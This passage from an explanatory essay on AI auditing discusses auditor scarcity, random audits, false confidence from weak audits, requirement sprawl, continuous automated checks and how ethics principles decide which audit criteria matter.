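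Auditors are also scarce. British assurance companies report difficulty finding people with the necessary mix of technical, legal and governance skills. But a regulator doesn't have to audit every company. In the invented example above, thorough audits of a random 5% of companies would be enough to make compliance worthwhile, provided that the audits reliably found violations and companies knew about them. Lam and colleagues suggest another way to reduce auditors' work, which is to have the company run the tests and the auditor check their quality. They concede that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor could limit that risk by repeating a random sample of the company's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

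A weak audit may be worse than none if it gives people false confidence. A city that sees a chatbot's certificate might skip a test it would otherwise have run. Graded assurance levels are meant to prevent this by showing how much the auditor could verify. They could help professional buyers, but a member of the public may notice only that the company passed an audit. Auditors could list what they did not check at the top of the report, though nobody seems to have tested whether readers would take notice.

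Many engineers fear that assurance will take up time they could spend making the system safer, and its demands can grow. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for auditing robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change) from earlier research and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the final list had 44 items. People who rate requirements one at a time have little reason to reject any of them, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the full set makes real audits more effective.

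One way to reduce paperwork is to set a result that the system must achieve and let engineers decide how to achieve it. For example, a limit on how many claimants the system wrongly flags needs less paperwork than a rule for every stage of development. This approach works less well for rare disasters. Auditors cannot wait to count how often a model helps someone build a weapon, so for the most capable models they will also have to examine safeguards and procedures.

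The hardest objection to answer is that AI systems change faster than auditors can check them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose replacing periodic audits with continuous automated checks, as many companies have done in cybersecurity. A failed check would immediately cast doubt on the claim it supported.

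Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing frameworks and found that they lacked the necessary automation. Their own framework scored well on the same benchmark, but they had designed the benchmark themselves, so the score is weak evidence that the framework works. Continuous checks can only cover what a computer can record. The benefits department's software could raise an alarm when the model flags more claimants than usual, but someone would still have to investigate the claims to find out how many of those people were honest.

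### What ethics principles still decide

All eight features assume that someone has already chosen the right things to check. Cen and Alur explicitly take the criteria as given. ISO 42001 mostly leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to the law, contracts and circumstances. An auditor can measure how many honest claimants a fraud model flags and how much fraud it misses, but can't determine by measurement how many false accusations are worth accepting to catch one more fraudulent claim.

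Principles give people a way to argue about that before the system is built, though they can't settle it by calculation either. A department that takes fairness seriously might set a maximum risk of a frozen payment for any group of honest claimants, and give the auditor that limit as a pass mark. People can also use principles to ask first whether to build the system at all, a question that lower error rates didn't answer for Microsoft's gender classifier.

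Principles are also useful for criticising audit criteria. New York City's bias audits leave out disability, so an independent auditor with full access could follow the law and still learn nothing about how a hiring tool treats disabled applicants. Because the audits don't collect the evidence that would show a problem, anyone who wants the city to add disability to the audits has to start from the principle that the tool should be fair to disabled applicants too.
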